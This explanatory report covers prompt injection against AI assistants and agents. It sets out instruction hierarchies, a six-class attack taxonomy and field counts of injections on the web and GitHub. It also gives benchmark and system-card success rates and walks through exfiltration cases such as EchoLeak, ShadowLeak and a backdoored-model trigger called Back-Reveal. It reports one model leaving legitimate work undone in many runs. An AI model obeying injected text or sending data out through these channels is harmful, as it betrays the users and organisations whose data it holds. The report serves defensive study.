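Some software projects keep instructions for coding agents in comments that do not show on the rendered page. A crude detector would flag these as prompt injection because they are hidden, address an AI and arrive as data. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for how its models should behave, gives text in a file or tool result no authority by default, but allows a higher-level instruction to delegate authority to it. If a developer tells an agent to follow the project's notes, obeying them is therefore correct.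 The delegation covers only what the developer could reasonably have meant, which would include a note about running the tests but not one about uploading passwords. It also does not make the file safe if strangers can edit it. In one disclosed attack on GitHub Copilot, a plain instruction in a source-code comment led to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine.

### Authority that the model has to learn

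A model reads its whole context as one stream of tokens. Markers in the stream show where the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result begin, and developers train the model to give these sources different amounts of authority, which creates an instruction hierarchy. In OpenAI's version, the root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's system messages rank second, followed by the application developer's instructions, the user's instructions and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

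Other vendors use similar rankings, but Damianakis and Psounis found that vendors disagree about how far a model should trust its own earlier messages. Tool descriptions rank high when the application's developer wrote them, but the Model Context Protocol treats them as untrusted by default because anyone might run the server that supplies them.

A model learns the hierarchy from examples that teach it to favour some sources, and it can get this wrong. It has no equivalent of a computer's permission system, where code checks each request and refuses the ones a user may not make. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the rules. Training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for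 the wrong reasons and then fail in a new situation.

Ye and colleagues found evidence of this last problem. They put identical web text inside the markers for five different sources and trained a simple classifier, known as a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activity. Because the text never varied, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. The probe gave passages in the style of the model's private reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85 per cent under the correct markers, 83 per cent with no markers, and 85 per cent when the markers attributed everything to the user. The model's internal representation of who had written a passage therefore depended mostly on the passage's style.

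That conversation is a single case on one small open model, although Ye and colleagues report similar results on others. Their behavioural experiment is more persuasive. They attacked several models with text that imitated the models' reasoning, then had another model rewrite it to remove the style but keep the argument. The rewriting cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

In a separate test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. With one attempt per attack, ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time on all but one model, while versions with imitated reasoning succeeded 56 to 70 per cent of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised familiar attacks without learning to recognise where text comes from. They tested no models newer than the GPT-5 family, so the percentages may not apply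 to current models.

### Six ways to construct an injection

Attackers can do more than imitate a trusted source. Damianakis and Psounis hold the request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker can change to make a model comply. They describe the model as making six decisions: it reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons given, judges the situation and chooses a form of response. An attacker can target each decision, which gives six classes of attack. In the table, a supplier's email is meant to make the assistant end Ines's summary with a weather report.

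| Class | What the attacker changes | Harmless paraphrase | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The email tells the assistant to add the weather, whatever else it was asked to do | Detecting drift from the user's task; training on the hierarchy |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The request sits in a box laid out like a notice from the assistant's own software | Marking data clearly and keeping it separate |
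| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to inspect | The request appears in a simple cipher or another language | Decoding text before filtering it |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The email says the head of purchasing needs the weather urgently | Checking claims of authority outside the prompt |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The assistant should play a newsreader, who always closes with the weather | Limits on adopted roles |
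| Output coercion | The form of the response | The reply must follow a fixed template whose last line is the weather | Checking the output and its format |

The classes describe pieces of text within an attack, so one attack often belongs to several classes. EchoLeak combined instruction manipulation with social engineering, since its email also gave the assistant a pretext to comply. Among 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks, the median template used two classes, and nearly all contained instruction manipulation. Some widely used benchmarks omit whole classes.

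A few rules settle most borderline cases. An attacker who claims to be in charge in ordinary prose, or gives a real-world excuse, is using social engineering. Faking the layout of a system message is structural spoofing, and setting the request in an invented world is scenario framing. The class stays the same whether the attacker types the text or hides it in an email.

Damianakis and Psounis call six an approximate number of classes and concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would also make sense. They compared their scheme with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier ones and found none that needed a seventh class. The comparison is less independent than it sounds, because they did the matching themselves and set aside 709 of the categories as describing something other than construction. The classes are most useful for planning varied tests. The classes don't indicate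 how dangerous an attack is, and in many of the thirteen real incidents the pair examined, the attackers' ingenuity lay in how the text or the stolen data travelled.

### Why security bodies aim to contain it

Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained but not, in practice, eliminated. The argument runs as follows:

1. Useful applications have to read text from people they don't trust. An assistant that never opened outside email could not tell Ines what the supplier wrote.
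2. That text reaches the model in the same stream as the trusted instructions, and nothing in the model enforces a boundary between them.
3. Training makes the model less likely to obey the wrong source, but cannot guarantee that it never will.
4. Attackers can reword a request almost endlessly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, so no test or list of banned phrases can cover them all.
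5. Some hostile text will therefore probably succeed eventually, and the rest of the system has to limit the damage.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), accepts this argument and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can usually fix confused deputies in older software, but David C thinks that attackers will always be able to trick a language model into misusing its privileges. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

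OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. This admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells the browser agent the post describes. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and its project leads say to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" (quoted in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*).

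None of these bodies offers a proof. The second premise describes today's models, and a future design might keep instructions and data apart. But separation alone would not solve every case. If Ines asks the assistant to do whatever her emails request, the instructions in those emails become part of the task, and the assistant has to judge which ones to act on. OpenAI advises users not to give agents such broad requests.

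### The comparison with SQL injection

Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Early web applications often built these commands by pasting in a visitor's input. A visitor who typed SQL in a field meant for a name could add their own command, and perhaps read or change the whole database.

The remedy was the prepared statement, also called a parameterised query. As Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains, the programmer writes the command in advance, with placeholders for the data. The database treats anything in a placeholder as a value, even if it looks exactly like a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, so the database can identify with certainty which part is the command.

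SQL injection and prompt injection both exploit the mixing of trusted commands with untrusted text, so Willison's name for prompt injection was reasonable. David C objects that the name encourages experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Marking an email as data helps, but the model still processes it the same way it processes instructions and may act on it. According to Respan, OWASP also concludes in its 2026 entry that there is no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

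The history of SQL injection is also discouraging because attacks peaked only around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on vulnerable databases, even though researchers had described the flaw in the 1990s. Safer defaults made it rare only after about a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are repeating this pattern with generative AI, this time without a complete remedy to adopt.

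### What training and system design can still achieve

OpenAI replies that prompt injection can be greatly reduced even if it can't be eliminated. It trained a model to attack its own browser agent, using a simulator to test and revise each injection before the final attempt. In one case, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office message. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. Its post gives no attack success rates from before or after these changes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

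Low success rates on ordinary injections, like those in Ye and colleagues' test, suggest that training stops many unsophisticated attacks. This is valuable because it makes attacks harder and protects people who encounter hostile text by chance. Training protects much less well against someone who studies a particular system and keeps revising the attack. Evidence on success rates is needed to judge how much less, but a low average success rate is not enough protection for an assistant that can make large payments.

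The other reply is that ordinary software can guarantee some properties even when the model follows an injected instruction. Willison quotes a rule from research on secure agent designs: once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any consequential action. David C passes on a similar rule that a model processing someone's text should keep only the privileges that person would have, so an assistant reading a stranger's email could do no more than the stranger could.

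This reply is compatible with the argument for containment, because such designs are meant to prevent particular harms, but they leave the model as easy to fool as before. Damianakis and Psounis note that even the strongest of them protect only the flow of actions and data. A block on outside mail, for example, would not stop an injected email from making the assistant leave the late-delivery penalty out of Ines's summary.

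## How often prompt injection occurs and how often it works

The damage that injected text does to an assistant depends on two rates. One is exposure, the share of the emails, pages and files it reads that contain an injection. The other is the attack success rate, the share of those injections that reach the attacker's goal. Together they give the expected number of hijacked runs:

successful injections = items read × share containing an injection × share of those that succeed

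How often prompt injection occurs is easy to confuse with how often it works. In a benchmark with a 20 per cent success rate, the testers include an injection in every test, so the result doesn't show how often an assistant in everyday use will encounter one. A survey that finds ten injections per million web pages doesn't show how many of them work, and most may have no effect on any model.

### Injections on the open web

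In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts in the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. Two reviewers checked the 27,860 matches, handling near-identical ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 as injections. Many of the rest were tutorials, documentation or news about prompt injection. The team found 3,312 more injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

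Only the Common Crawl results can support an estimate of exposure, because the team queried the other two sources specifically for injections. In Common Crawl, the team found about 10 injections and 8 affected pages per million addresses. A few sites could change those rates considerably, because the affected pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and one template, a request for a story on some topic, appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

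Site operators wrote 81 per cent of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18 per cent were in job advertisements, product listings and similar material that people had posted on someone else's platform, and 2 per cent were in comments and other user posts. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display.

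Few of the people who wrote these injections seem to have wanted to steal anything. In the full collection, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, mostly by asking for random numbers or endless nonsense. A further 4,093 were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 asked for a system prompt or other secrets, though 157 contained commands, such as one to delete a database. These groups overlap because one text can have several purposes. Up to 7,189 injections had a defensive purpose, so counting only hostile text might give little more than half the total.

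All these figures come from keyword searches, which miss unusual wording, encoded text, most languages other than English and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out much of what is behind a login, and it cannot capture pages that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections. They report that 99 per cent of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but many of their search phrases were commands of that kind, so subtler injections may be common but not match the search.

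To test whether models obey this text, the team selected 100 injections with different wording and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text without markup, the HTML source, the raw server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

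Compliance with injected instructions was highest for plain text, averaging 3.9 per cent across all the models and reaching 8 per cent among the small ones. It was 1.1 per cent for HTML and for snapshots, and 0.2 per cent for raw responses. Khodayari and colleagues think that markup helps a model detect that a sentence is hidden from human readers, and that without the markup the same sentence looks like ordinary page content.

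Part of the drop occurred because some pages were too long for some models' context windows. The models failed to produce a usable answer, and so could not follow the injected instructions, in 20 per cent of the HTML runs and 26 per cent of the raw ones. The small models, which followed injected instructions most often, also handled long inputs worst. Snapshots give a cleaner comparison because only 3.5 per cent of those runs failed, although a snapshot of the rendered page may leave out some hidden text.

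In six runs, a model warned about the hostile instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German. The trials ended with the summary, so they cannot show whether an agent with tools would have done something harmful next.

### Hidden text on GitHub

Reading strangers' text is more dangerous for an agent on GitHub. Software projects use the site to store code, receive bug reports (called issues) and review proposed changes (called pull requests). Many projects now have agents that sort issues or review code, often with access tokens or a command line. Anyone with an account can write text those agents will read.

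Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments from August 2025 to September 2026. They first tried a keyword search, looking for 3,721 phrases in one month of material. Of the 123 candidates left after basic filtering, 116 were false alarms. Some were ordinary English, and others were tests of injection detectors or security reports that quoted an attack.

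They therefore searched for hidden text instead of particular wording. Their program extracted HTML comments, which GitHub never displays but an agent reading the raw text receives in full. About 4.9 million items contained such comments. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141. A comparison with each project's history showed that 7,890 contained only text that GitHub had copied from the project's own templates. Nakibly and Babo reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281, about 16 per million items searched.

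| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent leaves a marker claiming a task so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to comment in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | A template tells agents not to edit the section reserved for people |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A bug report tells the agent that sorts issues to reveal an access token |

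The 43 attacks amount to one in 3.3 million items. Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack if it tried to make another party's agent act against that party, whoever wrote it. A single account posted 11 of the 43, all of them issues that told agents to promote its own repositories. Six others sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works, but Nakibly and Babo kept them because those services can also receive real secrets. A stricter definition would lower the count, but the search also missed every injection that its author did not hide.

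The classifying models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of these. The models had given the other 11 genuine attacks a different label.

The average rate is a poor guide for a prominent project. Repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic received 19 of the 43 attacks. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read how the project set up its agent. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool, received four attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the four attacks were numbered from 21,573 to 28,901, or roughly one per 2,000 items. Measuring from the first attack to the last exaggerates the rate somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain why it is more than a thousand times the average.

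Exposure varies just as widely between kinds of document. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-Based Resume Screening* (2026), which Nakibly and Babo cite for comparison, found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of CVs. Job applicants have a direct reason to influence the reader and can guess that it may be a machine. Nakibly and Babo also compare their own rate of 16 per million with 13 per million on the open web, but the web figure includes cases from targeted searches and falls to about 10 without them. Neither field study covered email, the route that EchoLeak and ReLeak used.

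To estimate how well the attacks worked, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models acting as the targeted agents. The agents had imitation tools that recorded requests to run commands without running them. Each model answered once with the hidden text present and once with HTML comments removed. An action counted as a success only if the model took it in the first case but not the second.

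Four models never carried out an attack. The fifth, OpenAI's small and fast gpt-5.6-luna, carried out eight, or 19 per cent, one of them only partly. It followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict, such as a label approving an issue, and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. Cheap, fast models suit an agent that runs on every new issue, so this model's result may matter most in practice.

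The four zeros are uncertain because, with only 43 attacks and one answer to each, a model with a true attack success rate of several per cent could still show none succeeding. Claude Opus 5.5 also returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs, which blocked the attacks but left the legitimate work undone.

No attack succeeded against any model once the researchers removed the comments. A filter that did this would take little effort, but it would also delete the markers, notices and settings that make up 98 per cent of the findings. Nakibly and Babo recommend deleting hidden text only if someone outside the project wrote it. An attacker could instead put the instruction in the visible part of the issue, which the replay did not test.

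### Evidence of growth

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's threat researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl for known phrases, had a Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They found that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google's post gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. It also does not explain whether the researchers corrected for changes in the size of the archive, which holds two to three billion pages a month. Three months is a short period, and a single operator could move the total by adding a template to a large site.

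Most of the injections the researchers found were pranks, search-engine promotion, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site lured AI readers to a page that streamed endless text. The researchers also found a few attempts at data theft and some commands to delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. They did not see significant use of the more advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

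On GitHub, Nakibly and Babo found 7.0 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI agents for every million issues and pull requests opened in June 2026, and 15.4 per million in September. Most of the growth came from projects coordinating their own agents. Attacks showed no sign of increasing. There were 15 in June, 11 of them from one account, then 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue does not remove its text, so agents can still read it.

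### Benchmarks and competitions

Laboratory tests, by design, do not measure how often agents encounter prompt injections. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known example. It gives an agent an ordinary task and simulated tools, such as a mailbox or a bank account, then places an injection in a tool's output. It scores whether the agent did what the attacker wanted and whether it finished the user's task. Without the second measure, an agent that refused everything would look perfectly safe. WASP later applied a similar approach to web-browsing agents.

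Scores from the early benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, because vendors have replaced the models and trained their successors against the published attacks. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard for a newer benchmark, lists five models tested in May 2026. Attacks succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 16.6 per cent against Kimi K2.5, and between 27 and 30 per cent against GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All five have newer successors or rivals, so the spread between them is more useful than any single score. It suggests that the choice of model could make a nearly threefold difference in risk between otherwise identical assistants.

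Researchers report much higher success rates when they concentrate on one weak point. *"Your AI, My Shell"* (2025), another study that Nakibly and Babo cite, reports success rates of up to 84 per cent against AI code editors. Its attacks used poisoned rule files, which the editor treats as project instructions. The 84 per cent figure comes from the most favourable combination of attack and target, so it should not be treated as an average.

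In public competitions, people devise the attacks. Entrants in LLMail-Inject wrote emails intended to hijack a simulated email assistant that had defences, so it is the closest of these tests to the company assistant's situation. In another contest, held for the machine-learning security conference SaTML, entrants tried to extract a secret from a defended chatbot. Damianakis and Psounis combined the data from both contests and found that about 2 per cent of distinct submissions achieved their objective.

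That 2 per cent is the share of submissions that succeeded, not the chance that a given attacker succeeds. Entrants could send many versions and learn from the failures, and their early attempts may have been little more than probing. A team that succeeded with two of 100 emails would have a 2 per cent success rate but would still have hijacked the assistant. The figure also covers only distinct submissions, so a successful email counts once, although a real attacker could send it to a thousand companies.

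According to Damianakis and Psounis, LLMail-Inject entrants also relied on kinds of attack construction that standard benchmarks underrepresent. A model could therefore do well on a benchmark and still be weak against the attacks people devise against a live target.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Most benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed. The defence's developers can study that set, and even if they sincerely try to improve security, they may end up training a model to recognise those particular examples. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack around the defence. For example, the attacker might replace a phrase that a filter blocks, or rewrite a command as a routine procedure if the model has learned to distrust commands. The attacker keeps trying until something works or the budget runs out.

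Published defences tend to look much weaker when tested this way. Damianakis and Psounis cite automated attackers, trained by trial and error, that have defeated defences trained into models. Ye and colleagues exposed the same weakness on a smaller scale with their imitated-reasoning attacks. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore good evidence that a defence stops copies of known attacks, but weak evidence that it stops new ones.

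Some real attackers already adapt a little. One attacker in the GitHub study submitted the same request to a project twice, disguising the characters the second time to get past filters.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. The more useful cards give the success rate by setting, by number of attempts and with safeguards on or off. Results for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely with these conditions. VentureBeat reports from the February 2026 system card that all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment failed without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical screen with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent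 with them.

Opus 4.6's injection rate was 0 per cent in one of its developer's tests, 17.8 per cent in another and 10.7 per cent on LivePI. The tests used different attacks and settings, so none of these figures is a general injection rate for the model. The safeguards helped protect the screen-based agent, but an attacker allowed 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time.

Later models do better in at least some settings. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card of June 2026, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, against 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts per scenario, so the remaining risk depends heavily on what the percentage measures. If 0.41 per cent is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, attacks succeeded in about one scenario in 240. If it is the share of individual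 attempts that succeeded, 200 attempts would produce an average of 0.82 successes per scenario. Both readings are consistent with a fivefold improvement over Opus 4.8.

According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injections and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. About one in 35 indirect test attacks therefore succeeded, compared with one in 10,000 direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar gap in OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6, with attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeding more often.

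The gap matters for the company assistant because strangers can put text in emails and web pages. It does not prove that indirect injections are inherently hundreds of times more effective, since the two test sets may differ in difficulty. The headline percentages also omit the number of attempts allowed and the safeguards in place, which the Opus 4.6 results show can change a rate several times over. The percentages predate OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, so they do not describe the company's newest models.

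Developers choose their own attacks, settings and scoring rules, so comparisons between companies are unreliable. If the attack success rate falls from one model to the next on a company's unchanged test, that is stronger evidence of progress. However, the developer may have trained the newer model on attacks much like those in the test.

### Why field and laboratory figures differ

Most prompt injections found outside the laboratory were not written to defeat a particular assistant. Website operators paste a familiar sentence into their pages and leave it there for years. Khodayari and colleagues found archived copies from 12 months earlier for some of the affected pages, and 66 per cent of those copies already contained an injection. The operators rarely learn whether a model obeyed, so they have little information for improving the text. Laboratory attackers know the target, see the result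 and try again.

The definitions of a successful attack differ too. In the web trials, an attack succeeded if the model wrote random numbers instead of a summary. In an agent benchmark, the attacker may need the model to make a particular tool call with the right recipient and contents. A 4 per cent success rate in the first kind of test can therefore involve less danger than a 1 per cent rate in the second.

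Field studies are the better source for exposure, motives and trends, though they cover only what their searches can find. They can't measure how often attacks succeed in live products, because the outcomes appear only in the private logs of the company that ran the agent. Replays fill part of that gap by testing real attacks, but they only approximate the prompts, tools and safeguards. Benchmarks and adaptive tests show how a system might behave against a capable attacker, but not how many such attackers exist.

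Estimating the risk to the company assistant requires both kinds of evidence. Suppose it opens ten million web pages a year and those pages resemble the crawl. About 80 would contain an injection, and at the plain-text rate of 3.9 per cent the assistant would obey about three, probably by producing nonsense. It would encounter an injection seeking secrets roughly once in 15 years. This estimate covers only general browsing, and only explicit text that a keyword search can detect.

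Someone who wants the price list can email Ines instead of waiting for the assistant to find a web page. The assistant will almost certainly read the email, and the sender can keep rewording it. The figure of 8 pages per million is therefore irrelevant, and the nearest evidence comes from tests that allowed repeated attempts. Their success rates against Opus 4.6 alone ranged from zero in a restricted coding environment to 78.6 per cent on a graphical screen without safeguards. Neither setting is a mail assistant, so the company would have to attack its own system, with its real tools and permissions, to find out where in that range it falls.

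## Data exfiltration through tools and outputs

How much data an attacker can steal through a successful injection depends on what the assistant can read and where it can send data. Willison sums up the OWASP AI Exchange's three conditions for a leak as the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. A team can check for these conditions before an attack by reading its list of tools and data sources.

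### Whether each condition is necessary

Data exfiltration requires access to private data, a term that has to cover more than confidential documents. Around the start of December 2026, a developer found that ordinary queries to the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud were returning English text addressed to his AI agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained a request for the computer's login name, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's own instructions and permitted tools. Almost any coding agent could supply this information. Alibaba Cloud described the text as a measure against automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any other agent did.

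The case also shows that "untrusted content" has to be defined broadly. The text came from the developer's own cloud provider over a connection with a valid certificate, which proves where a message came from but not that an agent should follow its instructions.

Data can leak without any untrusted content, as when an email is misaddressed, and an attacker can also steal it without such content by tampering with the model in advance. Zhang and Pei (2026) demonstrated this in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* with an attack called Back-Reveal. They fine-tuned three open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and republish, so that certain combinations of ordinary words acted as a trigger. One trigger was a question that mentioned both a streaming program and a streaming site. When triggered, the model fetched the user's stored details from memory, encoded them and sent them to the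 attacker's server in the address of what looked like a search request. It also answered the question, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

The trigger worked in 94 to 99 per cent of test queries that contained it. Triggers of two or more words activated by mistake in at most 0.3 per cent of 5,000 ordinary queries, and the models' scores on a general quality test fell by less than 1 per cent. A company testing such a model on everyday tasks would probably notice nothing wrong. Filters on retrieved text did not stop the theft because they do not inspect outgoing data.

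Zhang and Pei also estimate that a five-turn conversation would leak nearly eight of ten fields in a user's profile. That figure is weaker evidence because they calculated it from single-turn results and assumed a user who keeps answering follow-up questions. The attack also needs an agent with both stored memory and unrestricted web access. Even so, the attack shows that the second condition is too narrow for a baseline. A better condition is that someone other than the user can steer the model through its input or its parameters.

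The third condition, a channel out, is necessary by definition. Teams mostly go wrong here by failing to recognise a channel.

### Problems that resemble exfiltration

Oversharing happens inside the organisation, for example when the assistant answers an employee's question from a contract that the employee isn't allowed to read. Blocking outgoing traffic would not prevent it, because the search has failed to enforce a permission. Oversharing also makes exfiltration worse, because an attacker who controls the assistant can take whatever it can read.

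A model can also reproduce text from its training data. That text comes from the model's parameters rather than its context window, so it can appear even when the model has no tools or documents. Fixing this is mainly up to the developer, who chooses the training data.

A leaked system prompt usually goes to the user who asked for it. The leak is serious if the prompt contains a secret such as a password, which developers should keep out of prompts.

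An employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot the company has not approved moves the data out of the company without anyone tricking the model. Approved tools, contracts and staff rules address this problem. An injection later in the same conversation can still reach the pasted data through the chat history.

### The channels out

The most direct channel is a tool that can write or send data. MITRE ATLAS includes this as a technique, and Zenity, a security company that helped write the entry, lists variants that use emails, documents, customer records and generated images. The stolen data travels in the tool's normal input fields, so the call can look legitimate.

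A tool that opens web pages can leak data in the address it requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search the inbox and visit an address containing what it found. The request came from the vendor's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on its own computers.

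An assistant's answer can leak data through the links and images it contains. Links send the data only if the user clicks them, but images can load automatically and send it without a click. *Trust No AI* notes that a link can carry data in characters the user cannot see, and that Amazon stopped such leaks in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links. Willison lists 17 products in which researchers found attacks through links or images between April 2023 and June 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

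Stolen data can also leave through name (DNS) lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numeric address through a name server. If the site's name contains stolen text, the attacker's name server receives that text in the lookup, even if the page never loads. A filter that checks only web requests will miss this.

An agent can leak data without an obvious transmission by writing it to a shared document or record. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read bug reports from strangers, read private repositories and open pull requests. A bug report containing injected instructions could therefore make an agent copy private material into a pull request that the attacker could read, without anything leaving GitHub.

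Logs can also leak data. Many systems record prompts, tool results and answers for debugging, and more people may have access to those copies than to the originals. If the log viewer loads images, a developer who opens an old conversation can trigger an image request that the chat interface had blocked.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) met all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot and bypassed several separate controls. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

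The first control was a classifier that checked incoming text for injections. The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.

Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. The researchers wrote a long message with headings on common topics, such as staff onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions under each so that many different questions would match some part of it. Copilot searched outside mail together with internal documents, so no control applied at this stage.

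Once in the context window, the instructions directed Copilot to pick out the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because an outsider's text pointed the model to data the outsider had no right to read. The missing control was least privilege, the rule that each part of a system should have only the access it needs.

Copilot could not send email on its own, so an attack had to use its answer to get data out. Microsoft's software removed ordinary outside links from answers but missed a valid alternative notation that puts the address on a separate line from the link text. A link written this way allowed an attack that needed one click. The researchers then used the same notation for an image, which the browser tried to load automatically.

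The last barrier was the content security policy, a list of domains the browser may load from. The list did not include the attacker's server, but it did include a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The browser therefore contacted the Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

The email also told its reader not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. Reddy and Gujral say the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

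Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Outsiders cannot check this, because Microsoft holds the records of its own service.

Reddy and Gujral list the defences they would expect to stop each stage of the attack, but they worked from published accounts and ran no experiments. One of these defences is a strict content security policy, which Copilot already had. The attack bypassed it through a single permissive entry.

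### Copilot again, Agentforce and Rovo

The list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025 also included Bing, and a year later researchers used Bing in the same way. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack in which the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address and Copilot treated text inside that address as a request. Copilot disabled images only after finishing its answer, but the browser loaded them while the answer was still arriving. Bing's image search then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has patched the flaw, and WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reported no public evidence of exploitation at the time of disclosure.

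Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with customer records, had a similar weakness. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity's researchers found a flaw called SalesBleed. An outsider put hidden instructions in a public form for sales enquiries. When an agent later processed the record, it retrieved company names and deal sizes and leaked them through name lookups, which evaded Salesforce's filter on outside addresses. Zenity reported the flaw in June, and Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August. Agentforce had a similar flaw in 2025, ForcedLeak, which Ravia described to The Hacker News (2025) as a variant of EchoLeak.

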